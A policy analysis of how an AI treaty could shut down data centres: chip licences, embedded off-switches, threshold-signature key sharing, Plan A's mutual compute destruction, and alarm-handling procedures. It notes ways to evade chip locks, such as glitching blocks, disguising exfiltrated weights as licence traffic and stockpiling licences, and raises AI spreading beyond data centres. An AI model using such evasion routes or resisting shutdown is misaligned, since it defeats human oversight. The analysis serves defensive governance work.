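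Petrie's basic version numbers the licences, and the chip permanently records each one it has used so that the owner cannot use it again. Existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits of suitable memory for this. If a chip had 100 spare bits and used one for each licence, every licence would have to last about 18 days for the chip to work for five years. In 18 days the example site can perform 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Petrie's alternative, in which the chip requests permission with a fresh random number, avoids this limit but makes the system more complicated.

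### Thousands of switches in one chip

Because a single lock gives an attacker only one target, Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed spreading thousands of small locks, called security blocks, across each new chip. Each block contains a random number generator, a circuit that checks signatures, and a counter for the allowance. The block also performs a small task that the chip needs, such as adding numbers or directing data left or right, and stops performing it when the counter reaches zero.

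To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the ordinary circuits beside them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Petrie also suggests using several different block designs on the same chip, so that a flaw in one design would not unlock every block.

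Petrie's main design partly answers Ansari's doubts about the security of such small circuits. The blocks store only public keys, so measuring their power use would reveal no secret. Disturbing the voltage might make one block skip a check, but an attacker would need this to work on thousands of them. Both arguments concern a paper design, since Petrie reports no simulation or prototype. He estimated the size of the blocks from the published sizes of similar circuits.

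The blocks also have to send their random numbers out of the data centre, about 10 kilobytes per chip for each renewal. At the example site, daily renewals would send out 1 gigabyte a day. If someone could disguise stolen data as random numbers, they could get a terabyte of model weights out in less than three years, even if network taps blocked all other traffic. Petrie acknowledges that this traffic may worry operators, particularly at sites with no outside connection. Longer licences would reduce the traffic.

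### When a message does not arrive

An owner can block a stop order by unplugging the network cable or shielding the building against radio signals, and nobody can send an order to a chip whose location is unknown. A chip that has received the order must also keep it stored when the power is off, or the owner could cancel it by restarting the chip.

A missing message stops a licensed chip, because the chip runs only until its allowance runs out. This makes licences one of the few tools that could work on hidden capacity. Inspectors would not have to find a secret building if the chips inside needed licences and the authority refused to issue them. A state could request licences for chips it claimed to keep at a declared site, but if a random check showed that those chips were missing, the authority could stop renewing their licences. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT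 for AI* (2025) similarly discusses chips that depend on a signal, so that suppliers could switch them off if someone diverted them.

If chips need regular licences to run, a failed connection can shut down honest users. Suppose a damaged cable cuts the example site off from the licensing authority for three days. If the chips stop only when ordered to, customers notice nothing. If the chips have one-day licences, all 100,000 stop within a day. A short blackout could also stop the whole site until it received new licences, because in both of Petrie's designs a chip loses its remaining allowance when it loses power.

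Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links and hand-delivered storage devices as backup ways to deliver them. The authority would also have to protect its private keys. If an attacker destroyed every copy, no one could renew the licences and the chips would be permanently useless. If an attacker stole a key, every chip that accepted it could run indefinitely. Keeping copies in several countries would guard against the loss of a key but create more places where it could be stolen, so some designs require several parties to sign each licence.

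OpenAI has adopted a similar default for its own AI agents. Axios reports that when a monitoring system raises an alarm, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Such a pause does a company little harm, but a treaty authority that stopped a national data centre whenever it was unsure would soon lose governments' support.

Combining a licence with a stop order would limit the main weakness of each. The authority could issue seven-day licences and use a stop order in an emergency. An honest site that renewed its licence every day could keep running through a six-day outage, while a cheat that blocked the stop order could keep running for at most seven more days.

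### How long a licence should last

The licence period determines how much computing a state can do after the authority decides to stop it. The table shows the most computing the site with 100,000 chips could do on one licence.

| Licence period | Computation before it expires | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP | A seventh of MIRI's limit |
| 6 hours | 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP | Just under MIRI's limit |
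| 1 day | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.5 times MIRI's limit |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | A quarter of a run of 10²⁶ |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | A whole run of 10²⁶ |

With a 30-day licence, the site could start a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the day of a renewal and finish before the licence expired. On average, a decision to stop would come halfway through the period, leaving 15 days and about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With one-day licences, a cheating site could complete at most 3.5% of such a run after the decision, so shortening them further would achieve little if the limit were 10²⁶ FLOP. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, licences would have to last less than seven hours, and any connection outage longer than that would shut the site down.

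The authority could set different licence periods for different sites. A site with 1,000 chips can perform only 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP in seven days, so even under MIRI's limit it could have a week-long licence. But if the authority renewed licences without checking the site's records, a forbidden run could continue from one licence to the next, however short the periods were.

An allowance of computation, unlike an allowance of time, lasts longer if the chip is used less. If each chip received 10²⁰ FLOP, a busy one would use it up in about three days, while an idle one could keep most of it for months. A state that expected a shutdown might save up its allowances. Under Petrie's firmware design it might also save unused licences, so he suggests that the authority issue more only after the chips provide signed evidence that they have used the old ones. The random numbers in his later design reduce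 the problem, because a block accepts a licence only for its current number, so an owner cannot stockpile licences.

### Chips and models that a licence cannot reach

Most of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips would have to receive the feature after their sale. Scher and colleagues point out that owners could refuse the firmware update. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty and of future purchases, but that would put little pressure on a government that buys from its own chipmakers. A treaty could instead apply Article VII and require owners to keep chips without the feature switched off or under constant inspection, but that would not affect hidden chips.

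New chips would take years to replace the old, though Scher and colleagues are optimistic that technicians could retrofit existing chips within one to two years if inspectors were already tracking those chips. CNAS argued that only a few allied countries would have to cooperate, because they control the supply chain for the most advanced chips. That makes sense for export controls, but under a treaty, Chinese factories would have to build in the same feature, and American inspectors would have to be able to confirm it.

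The host state may also hold the chips for years. Petrie designed the security blocks mainly to stop a secret private project with about $1 billion from unlocking more than 10,000 chips, and treats defence against a state as a more ambitious goal. A state might know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography or have helped to make the chips. Replacing the chips often would help, since *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* assumes that AI chips last about three years and that manufacturers fix known weaknesses in each new generation. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* explains that stronger security inside the chip could delay the whole product, which gives manufacturers a commercial reason to avoid it. Academics interviewed for that paper said hardware companies rarely ask leading security laboratories to test their products. At a declared site, the best safeguard is an inspector who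 can have the power cut, since a chip that works without a licence still needs electricity.

Stopping a site does not erase what it has already produced. A developer that saves a checkpoint every minute would lose only about a minute of training in a sudden stop, and could resume the run anywhere it could take the checkpoint. A finished model is even harder to contain, because a few hundred chips can run a large one. Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward to shut down an AI system that exists only in data centres, but they are unsure whether anyone could stop one that had spread to many personal computers. They suggest research into shutting down parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic pulses, and using cyber weapons. All of these could greatly harm people who had nothing to do with the AI.

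### Hospitals, firms and other users

Shutting down a data centre can also hurt people who have broken no rule. If 5,000 of the example site's chips are training a forbidden model, cutting off the whole building also stops the other 95,000. Those might be used to read scans for hospitals, detect fraud for banks or answer customers' questions. Scher and colleagues think data centres can probably be shut down "without much collateral damage", but they say this while explaining why the treaty need not keep data centres away from cities, so it is little evidence that a hospital relying on the site would be unharmed.

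The MIRI draft asks states to avoid keeping AI chips in the same declared facilities as unrelated ordinary computers, mainly because mixed sites are harder to monitor. Separation would also limit the harm from a shutdown, because inspectors could cut power to the AI chips without taking down other systems, such as a hospital's patient records. The draft's commentary concedes that separation may not be worth the trouble, since many data centres now mix the two.

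Licences allow a more selective stop because the authority can refuse them chip by chip. If inspectors had divided the site into groups of 256 chips and traced the forbidden run to 20 groups, they could stop about 5,100 chips and leave the rest running. This requires records that show which groups took part. Petrie suggests that later versions of the security blocks might permit only certain models or approved kinds of work, but he leaves the design to future research.

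A treaty could also exempt essential services from a shutdown. Suppose 2,000 chips at the site were always allowed to keep running for hospitals. Those chips would take about four years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP but only two weeks to complete one of 10²⁴. Under the higher limit, inspectors could leave them unchecked for months, but under MIRI's they would have to monitor them as closely as any other chips. Every company would have a reason to describe its work as essential, so the parties would need to agree on a list of exempt services before a crisis.

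Reducing the site's capacity in stages would give users time to move. Article VII lets the treaty's technical body restrict connections between chips and how fast they run. Inspectors could first limit the data passing between racks, which usually slows training far more than inference. If that did not resolve the problem, the authority could renew licences for only 20,000 chips, on which a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 145 days. Later, it could renew them for the exempt chips alone. Each stage leaves a cheat some computing power, so gradual reductions suit a high limit on training runs better than a low one. At MIRI's limit, even the 20,000 chips could complete a forbidden run in a day and a half.

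## Requiring several states to consent to a shutdown

Whoever holds the key that signs stop orders or licences can shut down the chips governed by them. If Washington alone held the key, it could shut down China's data centres during a tariff dispute, so Beijing would not install such chips. Some designs therefore divide the key among several states. People use "multilateral consent" to describe two different rules, which can have opposite effects.

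### Consent to run and consent to stop

In a consent-to-run system, chips work only while enough states keep signing their licences. In a consent-to-stop system, chips run until enough states sign a stop order. If five states hold keys and all five must sign, any one of them can refuse, which would stop the chips in the first system and keep them running in the second.

Most designs would not require every state to sign. If a licence needs signatures from k of n states, the chips stop once n − k + 1 states refuse, because fewer than k are then left to sign. With five states, a shutdown takes three refusals if the licence needs three signatures, and two if it needs four.

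A licence that needs four of five signatures therefore gives any two states the power to stop the chips, just as a stop order that needs two signatures would. The two rules differ when a state fails to answer, which may happen because its government has fallen, its connection is down or it has lost its key. Suppose two of the five states are silent and each rule requires three signatures. Any one of the other three can then stop the chips by refusing to sign a licence, whereas all three would have to sign a stop order.

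### Signing together without assembling the key

The simplest way to enforce a k-of-n rule is to store each state's public key in every chip and have the chip count the valid signatures. This shows who signed, but every chip needs an update whenever a state joins, leaves or replaces its key. A threshold signature avoids these updates. The chip stores one public key and checks one ordinary signature, which the states can produce only if at least k of them cooperate.

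The small RSA key from earlier shows how this can work. Its public part is the pair 33 and 3, and its private key is 7, which can be split into the pieces 2, 4 and 1. Raising a message to the 2nd, 4th and 1st powers and multiplying the results is the same as raising it to the 7th power. State A receives the pieces 2 and 4, state B receives 4 and 1, and state C receives 2 and 1. Any two states together have all three pieces, but each state alone lacks one.

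To sign the message 4, A and C agree that A will use the pieces 2 and 4 and that C will use the piece 1. A multiplies 4² by 4⁴, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4. C calculates 4¹, which is also 4. Multiplying the two results gives 16, the same signature that the complete key produced. A and C exchanged only their results, so neither had all three pieces. In a real system the pieces are random numbers hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows a practical way to work back from a result to a piece.

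For a three-of-five rule, the key could consist of ten pieces, each withheld from a different pair of states. Any three states together would have all ten pieces, but any two would lack the piece withheld from them. More compact methods give each state a single share. The states also have to create the shares jointly, because a state that generated the key and divided it could keep a copy.

Firms that store cryptocurrency for customers already sign transactions with threshold signatures, so that a thief who breaks into one machine cannot move the money. Applying them to AI chips is much less advanced, and Ansari rates training runs that need several parties' signatures as speculative.

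### Wrongful stops and failed ones

Requiring fewer signatures makes it easier to stop a violator, but also easier to stop an honest state. Suppose each of five states independently has a 5% chance each year of wrongly demanding a stop, whether from error or malice. If any one of them can stop the chips, the chance of a wrongful stop within a year is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If three must agree, the chance falls to about 0.12%, even if all demands made in the same year count as simultaneous.

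Suppose one of the five states breaks the treaty and refuses to sign, and each of the other four signs with a chance of 80%. The chance that at least three of them sign is 4 × 0.8³ × 0.2 + 0.8⁴, or about 82%. If an ally of the violator also refuses, the remaining three must all sign, and the chance falls to 0.8³, or about 51%.

| Signatures needed for a stop | Wrongful stop within a year | Breach stopped, violator has no ally | Breach stopped, violator has one ally |
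|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 99.8% | 99% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 97% | 90% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 82% | 51% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 41% | 0% |
| 5 of 5 | below 0.0001% | 0% | 0% |

Over ten years, requiring two signatures carries a 20% chance of at least one wrongful shutdown, compared with about 1% for three, so two is a less attractive choice than it looks over a single year. A government that thinks a forbidden run could end in human extinction would accept the 20% risk. A government mainly worried about its economy would want three signatures, even though a violator would then escape about one time in five.

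The 5% and 80% figures are invented, and the calculation also assumes that the states decide independently, which allies do not. If three of the five always vote together and have a 5% chance each year of wrongly demanding a stop, the risk of a wrongful shutdown under the three-signature rule is 5% a year instead of 0.12%. If one of those three breaks the treaty, only the two states outside the alliance will sign, so they can never reach the three signatures needed to stop it. States that rely on the same faulty instrument could also be wrong together. But clear evidence of a real breach might persuade all the neutral states at once, so dependence does not always make the rule perform worse.

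With only two states, neither signature rule works well. If both must sign a stop order, the violator always blocks it. If either can stop the chips alone, the innocent state can act against a violator, but the chance of a wrongful stop is almost 10% a year, or 64% over ten years. Adding a neutral third state and requiring two of the three signatures would cut the yearly risk of a wrongful stop to 0.7%, but the chance of stopping a real breach would drop from 80% to 64%. The United States and China would have to find a third state that both considered neutral.

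The parties could also give some signatures more weight. For example, a stop order against a Chinese site might require signatures from the United States and two of three neutral states. With the same probabilities, the chance of a wrongful stop would be about 0.04% a year, and a real breach would be stopped 72% of the time. Neither the United States nor the neutral states could order a stop without the other.

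### Which states or bodies would decide

FlexHEG, the secure processor sealed in with an AI chip, might require several states to sign any change to its software. Neither the manufacturer nor a single government could then quietly add a rule that shut down a rival's chips. But the requirement would also make flawed rules harder to fix. If an inspector found a loophole, the processor would keep enforcing the flawed version until enough states signed a correction, and a state using the loophole might be one of those asked to sign.

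The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses consent to run for mid-sized training, which American and Chinese inspectors must both approve. Its Executive Council, initially the same two countries, faces the problem described above, because a violator could veto its own punishment if both members had to agree. The draft partly avoids this by requiring states to switch off chips whose use the treaty's technical body cannot verify. The council does not have to find anyone guilty first, but control of the technical body becomes very valuable. In the earlier version on the If Anyone Builds It website, Article VII lets a technical secretariat choose and update the verification methods, so its officials could influence which sites passed without voting on a shutdown.

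A fixed cap on compute, such as the one in Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, would leave states less to decide. They would agree on the cap once and afterwards vote only on changing it or on whether a state had exceeded it. They would still need a rule for stopping a state that exceeded it.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is the most detailed scenario in which rival states can shut down each other's AI chips. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) published it in July as a recommendation, not a prediction. It describes "Plan A", a deal in which the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans in every way, until 2040. Software in the chips would eventually let either country halt them at any time, as Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains. That blog, whose author contributed to the plan's text, adds that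 the technology may not be ready in time, and that until then the two countries could use cruder kill switches or make the data centres easy to stop in other ways. Other countries, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to the AI and a share of the wealth.

Under Plan A, the chips run only while both countries consent, so either country can shut them down by refusing. A violator cannot block a shutdown, but a country's only protection against a wrongful one is its threat to respond in kind.

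### Mutual compute destruction

The plan reinforces that threat by putting each country's new data centres within reach of the other's army, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Each country's chips would also need encrypted "continue" messages from the other. If the deal collapsed, each country could destroy the other's new computers. AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the mutually assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

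*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a co-author of the plan, defends this arrangement. If the data centres were far from the rival, the two countries might fight over them, one might seize and keep its own, or both might decide that destroying them was not worth it. The Americans could not defend their data centres in Mongolia against China, but they could destroy them before leaving, so nobody would capture the chips or bomb the sites. Each country would also keep an agreed reserve of chips in "cold storage" to use if the deal failed, sized to reflect the balance of power before the deal.

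Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* doubts that either side would carry out its threat to destroy the other's data centres. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to strike first and suffer retaliation. By the same logic, China would hesitate to destroy American data centres because it would then lose its own, and an American government that expected this hesitation could cheat. China could then either destroy both countries' computers, an enormous and certain loss, or join the race and keep its own. Both countries would also lose chip factories and robots, which the plan places where the rival can destroy them because a country that kept them could soon rebuild.

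A signed order to halt a single site for a week would be easier to carry out than Plan A's shutdown, because the country that signs it would lose little. Plan A's threat is harder to believe because the countries would lose so much at once. This is a serious objection to any treaty that relies on a shutdown with such large losses.

Another difficulty is that, if the deal broke down, AI could improve too fast for governments to vote on a shutdown. Forethought expects the world's computing power to grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 under Plan A, and a hundredfold again by 2040. The deal would hold back software, because companies could research new algorithms but not use those judged too dangerous. AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power would make a runaway process of AI improvement five times faster. From this, Forethought calculates that such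 a process could run 25 times faster if the deal broke down in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it broke down in 2040. At the 2040 speed, a process that would have taken a year might take a day. The calculation depends on Plan A's choice to let computing power grow, and a treaty that froze the stock of chips would give its members more time to decide. Forethought leans towards holding hardware back at first and letting algorithms advance slowly.

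Forethought suggests programming reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but every false alarm would lead to an attack. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and the proposal would contradict that principle.

The scheme becomes harder to balance if a third power catches up. If some European data centres stood within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, the United States could not destroy Europe's capacity without China's help, nor could it stop China and Europe from breaking the deal together. A k-of-n rule has the same weakness when allies vote together, but here the rule would depend on where the data centres are, which is much harder to change than a signature scheme.

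### The missing decision procedure

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A describes in detail how each country could destroy the other's computers but barely describes how they would settle a disagreement before that point. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning after their release. Chinese regulators consider this acceptable, but American regulators want a ban. The US president calls Xi, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. More generally, governments in the scenario ban whatever a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", considers unsafe.

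The critic replies that agreements exist to limit this kind of bargaining. The World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes, for instance, is supposed to produce outcomes that a contest of strength would not. Governments would hesitate to give a rival power over their economies without knowing what procedure had to precede a shutdown. The critic also doubts that the lack of a specified procedure is an accident, since one that suited Washington would probably not suit Beijing, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

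One of the plan's authors replied in the comments that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. Even without one, the author added, public research and mutual exposure to destruction would improve on the present situation, in which countries already have to handle each dispute as it comes. *Five counterintuitive insights* takes the same side and argues more specifically that if all research is public, each country can keep its own regulator, and the regulators can compare rules and negotiate until they match, so nobody needs a single global body.

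That may work for routine safety rules, where a few months' delay does little harm, but it does not settle what happens if one government thinks a training run must stop immediately and the other disagrees. The reply compares Plan A with having no deal, but the critic argues that governments might not sign Plan A without a procedure for such disputes. A k-of-n rule could supply part of that procedure, but only if the United States and China both accepted that others could outvote them.

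AI Futures Project acknowledges that the plan is fragile. A co-author estimates about a 50% chance that the deal breaks down or seriously deteriorates in its first ten years. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman notes that individual members of the group gave the plan only a 3% to 15% chance of happening at all, and objects that the scenario assumes the political change it needs.

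### What American and Chinese experts have proposed

In September 2026 newspapers reported nuclear-style safeguards for AI proposed by American and Chinese security experts. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* attributes them to two people, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Their proposals, as reported, do not amount to a plan for joint control. Sisson wants only humans to be able to order AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang wants to prohibit AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons, to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, and to set up a military hotline for AI incidents.

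These all concern how armed forces use AI. None would let one country stop the other's data centres, and neither government had endorsed them. Both experts take part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have held since 2019. Sisson's earlier contribution to *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* also starts from military platforms. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) groups the official dialogue, which the two governments agreed on that month, with the voluntary confidence-building measures of the Cold War. Its channel for AI incidents could still let a state explain a suspicious event before others voted on a shutdown, but nobody in either government has publicly proposed sharing the keys.

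### What a host state can do anyway

No signature scheme can prevent a host state from switching off a data centre on its own territory, because the host controls the power supply. A k-of-n rule restrains only the other states. This matters most when the data centre belongs to another country. Under Plan A, Mongolia could cut the electricity to American data centres and Canada could do the same to Chinese ones, however many signatures the chips required. The treaty could forbid this and impose penalties, but both host governments would still gain a means of shutdown that is not among the plan's switches. *5 Plan A scenarios* finds the idea of siting data centres abroad useful but questions whether it is plausible.

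A host that wants to keep its chips running has an advantage too, since it may possess them for years. Its engineers can use that time to look for a way around the lock, and if they find one, the number of foreign signatures no longer matters. If they have a 10% chance of succeeding each year, the probability that the lock still works after three years is 0.9³, or 73%. A three-signature order that would stop a breach 82% of the time with intact locks would then stop it only about 60% of the time, and after six years only 44%.

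Regular replacement of the chips and random inspections would slow this decline. But if the locks failed and the chips were on the violator's territory, other states could use only sanctions or force. Plan A therefore puts the data centres near the rival, so that their location would still work as a threat after the keys had stopped working.

### Keeping the keys

A three-of-five scheme still works if any two shares are lost, and a thief would have to steal three to use it. With five of five, a thief would need every share, but losing one would disable the scheme. That loss would permanently stop every chip if the shares were used to sign the licences chips need to run, or make a shutdown impossible if they were used to sign stop orders.

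Licences also leave the key shares more exposed to attack. With one-day licences, the example site would need 100,000 signatures a day. Officials could not review each one, so every state would have a computer sign automatically and would intervene only to refuse. These computers would have to stay connected, and an attacker who disabled enough of them could shut down data centres around the world without stealing any shares. The shares for stop orders could stay offline in a vault because states would rarely use them, though fetching them might take hours. A treaty that combined licences with stop orders should therefore use separate keys for each.

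States can replace the shares without changing the public key in the chips. In the RSA example, they could replace the pieces 2, 4 and 1 with 3, 2 and 2, which also add up to 7. A thief who had stolen the old 2 and 4 could not combine them with the new third piece, 2, because the total would be 8. If states replace the shares regularly, a thief has to steal enough of them between two replacements. This works only if most states erase their old shares, which is hard to verify.

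Each state would also have to protect its share from its own officials. It could divide the share again, for example among its foreign ministry, parliament and supreme court. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's address system, already uses shared custody. At each of its two key facilities, seven volunteers hold credentials, and at least three must attend before staff can use the key that protects the top of that system. But the volunteers cooperate with each other, and the whole key sits inside a guarded device, so ICANN's experience is weak evidence of how shared custody would work among hostile states. All of these arrangements also depend on nobody breaking the mathematics behind the signature.

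### Pressure, withdrawal and deadlock

Protecting a state's key share from theft does not help if a stronger country can dictate how the state uses it. Three of five signatures amount to one state's decision if the other two signatories depend on that state for trade or defence. Threshold signatures may offer some protection, because the finished signature does not reveal which states took part. A small state could sign a stop order with less fear of punishment, although the other signatories would know, and the target would probably find out from one of them. Secrecy also lets a state deny responsibility for a stop that turns out to be wrong.

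When a state withdraws, the others can issue new shares that exclude it. If four states remain and the licence still needs three signatures, two refusals are enough to stop the chips, where it previously took three. The departing state's own chips are a bigger problem. If they need licences, they stop soon after the other states cease to sign, so the state loses its computing power. This discourages withdrawal but also signing, since no government could leave a treaty that had come to harm its interests without shutting down its data centres. If the chips stop only when ordered to, the state can disconnect them and keep using them after it leaves. Plan A's cold storage is a compromise between the two designs, as a country that leaves loses the new chips but keeps an agreed reserve.

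States may also fail to reach a decision. A deadlock stops the chips under licences but lets them run under stop orders, so the choice between the two determines who is harmed by it. A treaty could soften this by allowing temporary halts. For example, two of the five states might be able to stop a site for three days, after which the halt would lapse unless a third state signed. A mistaken three-day halt at the site with 100,000 chips would lose about 10²⁵ FLOP, or a tenth of the 29-day run. Each state would need a limit on how often it could call a halt, because two hostile states could otherwise renew it every three days.

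A state might also trigger a shutdown to win an unrelated dispute. The critic of *AI 2040* imagines that China, if its economy depended less on AI chips, could trigger the destruction of every country's chips and come out ahead. Forethought's figures suggest that China would lose computing power relative to the United States. In 2040 the plan would give the United States 35% of the world's computing power and China 20%, but the reserves in cold storage would follow the old proportions of 80% and 8%. A shutdown would therefore reduce China's capacity from more than half of America's to a tenth. The critic's argument concerns economic damage and Forethought's figures concern computing power, and a country can lose computing power relative to its rival but suffer less economic damage. Chinese and American officials would have to consider both, along with the risk that a future leader on the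 other side triggers a shutdown on impulse.

Limiting what a stop order can cover would make it less useful as a weapon. The chips could accept only orders that name a particular site and expire after a set period, so that states could not use a signature obtained for one suspected breach to close every data centre in a country. The treaty could also make states that demanded a wrongful stop pay for the losses, though compensation would help data centre owners more than patients harmed by delayed scans.

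### Nuclear locks and the Security Council

American nuclear weapons have carried coded locks, called permissive action links, since the 1960s. Soldiers with physical control of a weapon cannot arm it without a code from higher authority, just as the holder of a licensed chip cannot use it without permission. Around 1960, Britain hosted American Thor missiles under a dual-key arrangement that required an officer from each country to take part in a launch, so both states had to consent.

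Both precedents involved an easier problem than the treaty's. The United States built the weapons, its own forces guarded the warheads, and Britain was an ally, whereas a treaty's locks would sit in chips that a rival owned and perhaps made. A nuclear weapon also normally sits idle, so a missing code has no effect on an ordinary day, while a data centre without its licence stops serving customers at once. The critic of Plan A also points out that radar can detect a missile launch, but the two sides have no comparable signal that AI has become dangerous.

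The United Nations Security Council's voting rule resembles a k-of-n rule for consenting to a shutdown. A resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. If a treaty copied this rule for shutdown orders, a permanent member could break the treaty and veto any order against itself. The UN Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or force. Barring the accused state from voting on its own case would help if the treaty required every state to agree, but not much if it still required three signatures, because a violator would refuse to sign anyway.

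Shutdown by consent differs from a Security Council vote in what happens afterwards. A resolution depends on states to carry it out, and many have ignored one, while chips with working locks would shut down within seconds of a valid order. A veto in the Council can only prevent action, but if chips needed a licence signed by all five permanent members, any one of them could shut data centres down by refusing to sign. Abstaining would have the same effect, because the licence would still lack a signature.

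## Deciding whether an alarm is a violation

Before several states sign a stop order, they have to agree that another state has broken the treaty. The instruments give them only indirect evidence, such as a hash that does not match, a rerun with a different answer, or a power reading above what the declared work should need. Cankaya points out that a mismatch does not show what caused it. The prover may have falsified the record, but a cosmic ray may also have flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software may have mishandled an unusual case. A cheating state has little to fear from the checks if it can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction, but if the verifier treats every malfunction as a breach, false accusations will soon wreck the treaty.

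### Three causes of a failed check

A failed hash check reveals almost nothing about the cause, because a memory error looks the same as a forgery. A rerun is more informative because it shows how far the numbers differ and where the difference begins.

The pattern of failures can help investigators tell a fault from cheating. A hardware fault usually affects one machine and disappears when another machine repeats the work. A software error keeps recurring, but it should also appear at other sites that run the same version, including the verifier's own. Secret work uses chips and electricity, so cheating may leave traces in the power readings as well as the records. None of these signs is conclusive, because a damaged chip can give the same wrong answer for months, and a careful cheat would choose a violation that resembles a common fault.

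### Why an alarm may be no better than a coin toss

Suppose inspectors audit 10,000 sites, 1% of which are cheating, with a test that catches 90% of the cheating sites and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. On average, the test will flag 90 cheating sites and 99 honest ones, so more than half of the alarms will be false. This happens because there are 99 times as many honest sites as cheating ones.

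| | Cheating sites | Honest sites | Chance that an alarm means cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites audited | 100 | 9,900 | |
| Sites that fail one check | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| Sites that also fail an independent second check | 81 | 1 | 99% |
| The same, if half the false alarms have a lasting cause | 81 | 50 | 62% |

If inspectors act only when a second check of the same quality also raises an alarm, they avoid nearly all the false alarms, provided that the two checks' errors are independent. But they also miss 19 of the 100 cheats instead of 10.

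In the last row, half the false alarms come from a fault in the checking software, so running the same software again will repeat them. A power meter or a memory check would therefore be a better second test than a rerun.

The result also depends on how common cheating is, which nobody knows. A government that suspects 20% of its rival's sites are cheating would conclude from a single alarm that there is a 96% chance the site is cheating. A government that suspects 0.1% are cheating would put the chance at 8%. Both would have done the arithmetic correctly, so a treaty cannot leave each government to interpret alarms on its own.

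Frequent checks make the problem worse. Cankaya's example of 3,200 reruns a day adds up to about 1.2 million a year. If one honest rerun in 10,000 failed, the site would have about 117 false alarms a year. Reducing that to about one would require an error rate below one in a million. Nobody has measured this rate for a complete system. Cankaya wants engineers to find the typical false alarms and their causes before a treaty relies on the equipment.

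### From a repeated check to a formal accusation

Cankaya also wants the prover and verifier to agree in advance on a procedure that always ends in a finding of either error or malice. He has not written one and asks readers for suggestions. The procedure below combines his guarded computers with the deadlines in MIRI's draft treaty.

1. **Repeat the check.** The guarded computers run it again, then try it on spare machines. The verifier learns only whether the mismatch recurs. This takes hours, but the earlier commitment prevents the prover from replacing the record in the meantime.

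2. **Disclose more under seal.** The prover brings neighbouring records, maintenance logs and power readings into the sealed room. The computers release only an agreed finding, for example that the same chip caused eleven other errors that week. The verifier learns a little about how reliable the site is and how it schedules work. A cheating state could use the time to finish its run or to prepare an explanation. It could also write a convenient fault into the maintenance log, unless it had to commit to the log every day.

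3. **Admit inspectors.** They can count chips, follow cables and remove a suspect server for testing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* emphasises that such access can often substitute for technical tools that do not exist yet. But inspectors also see the building's layout, its security and perhaps unrelated military work. A cheating state could use a delay to move equipment.

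4. **Refer the case to the deciding body.** Other states now see the evidence, and a government that relied on a spy or a satellite may have to reveal what it can observe. The accused state can drag out the argument while its chips keep running.

Under Article XI of the draft by Scher and colleagues, an accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which they modelled the article, allows ten days for an explanation. If the explanation fails and the treaty's Executive Council calls for an inspection, the host state has 24 hours to open the site. During those hours, officials may watch the site and search anyone who leaves. The search matters because ten crews, each removing four servers an hour, could carry away 7,680 chips in a day.

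Even if the council decided instantly, inspectors would arrive six days after the complaint. By then the example site with 100,000 chips could have performed 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is twenty times MIRI's limit. These deadlines could work for a treaty with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, because the site would have reached only a fifth of it.

Temporarily halting the suspect chips would remove most of the benefit of delay. If the alarm concerned one group of 256 chips, an honest site would lose only about 0.3% of its capacity.

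### How the accused could block an inspection

The draft's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, can approve a challenge inspection only by consensus, so the accused state could block one. The accused state would also have to approve each inspector, although the treaty's technical body would keep lists of approved inspectors to speed this up. Each council member can also veto the technical body's decisions, so a state that refused an inspection could also stop the body from having unverifiable chips switched off.

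The draft limits inspections to 20 a year in each state's territory. A test with a 1% error rate, run once a year at each of 2,000 honest sites in a state, would produce about 20 false alarms, which could use up the whole allowance. A second, independent check with the same error rate would reduce the expected number to 0.2 a year.

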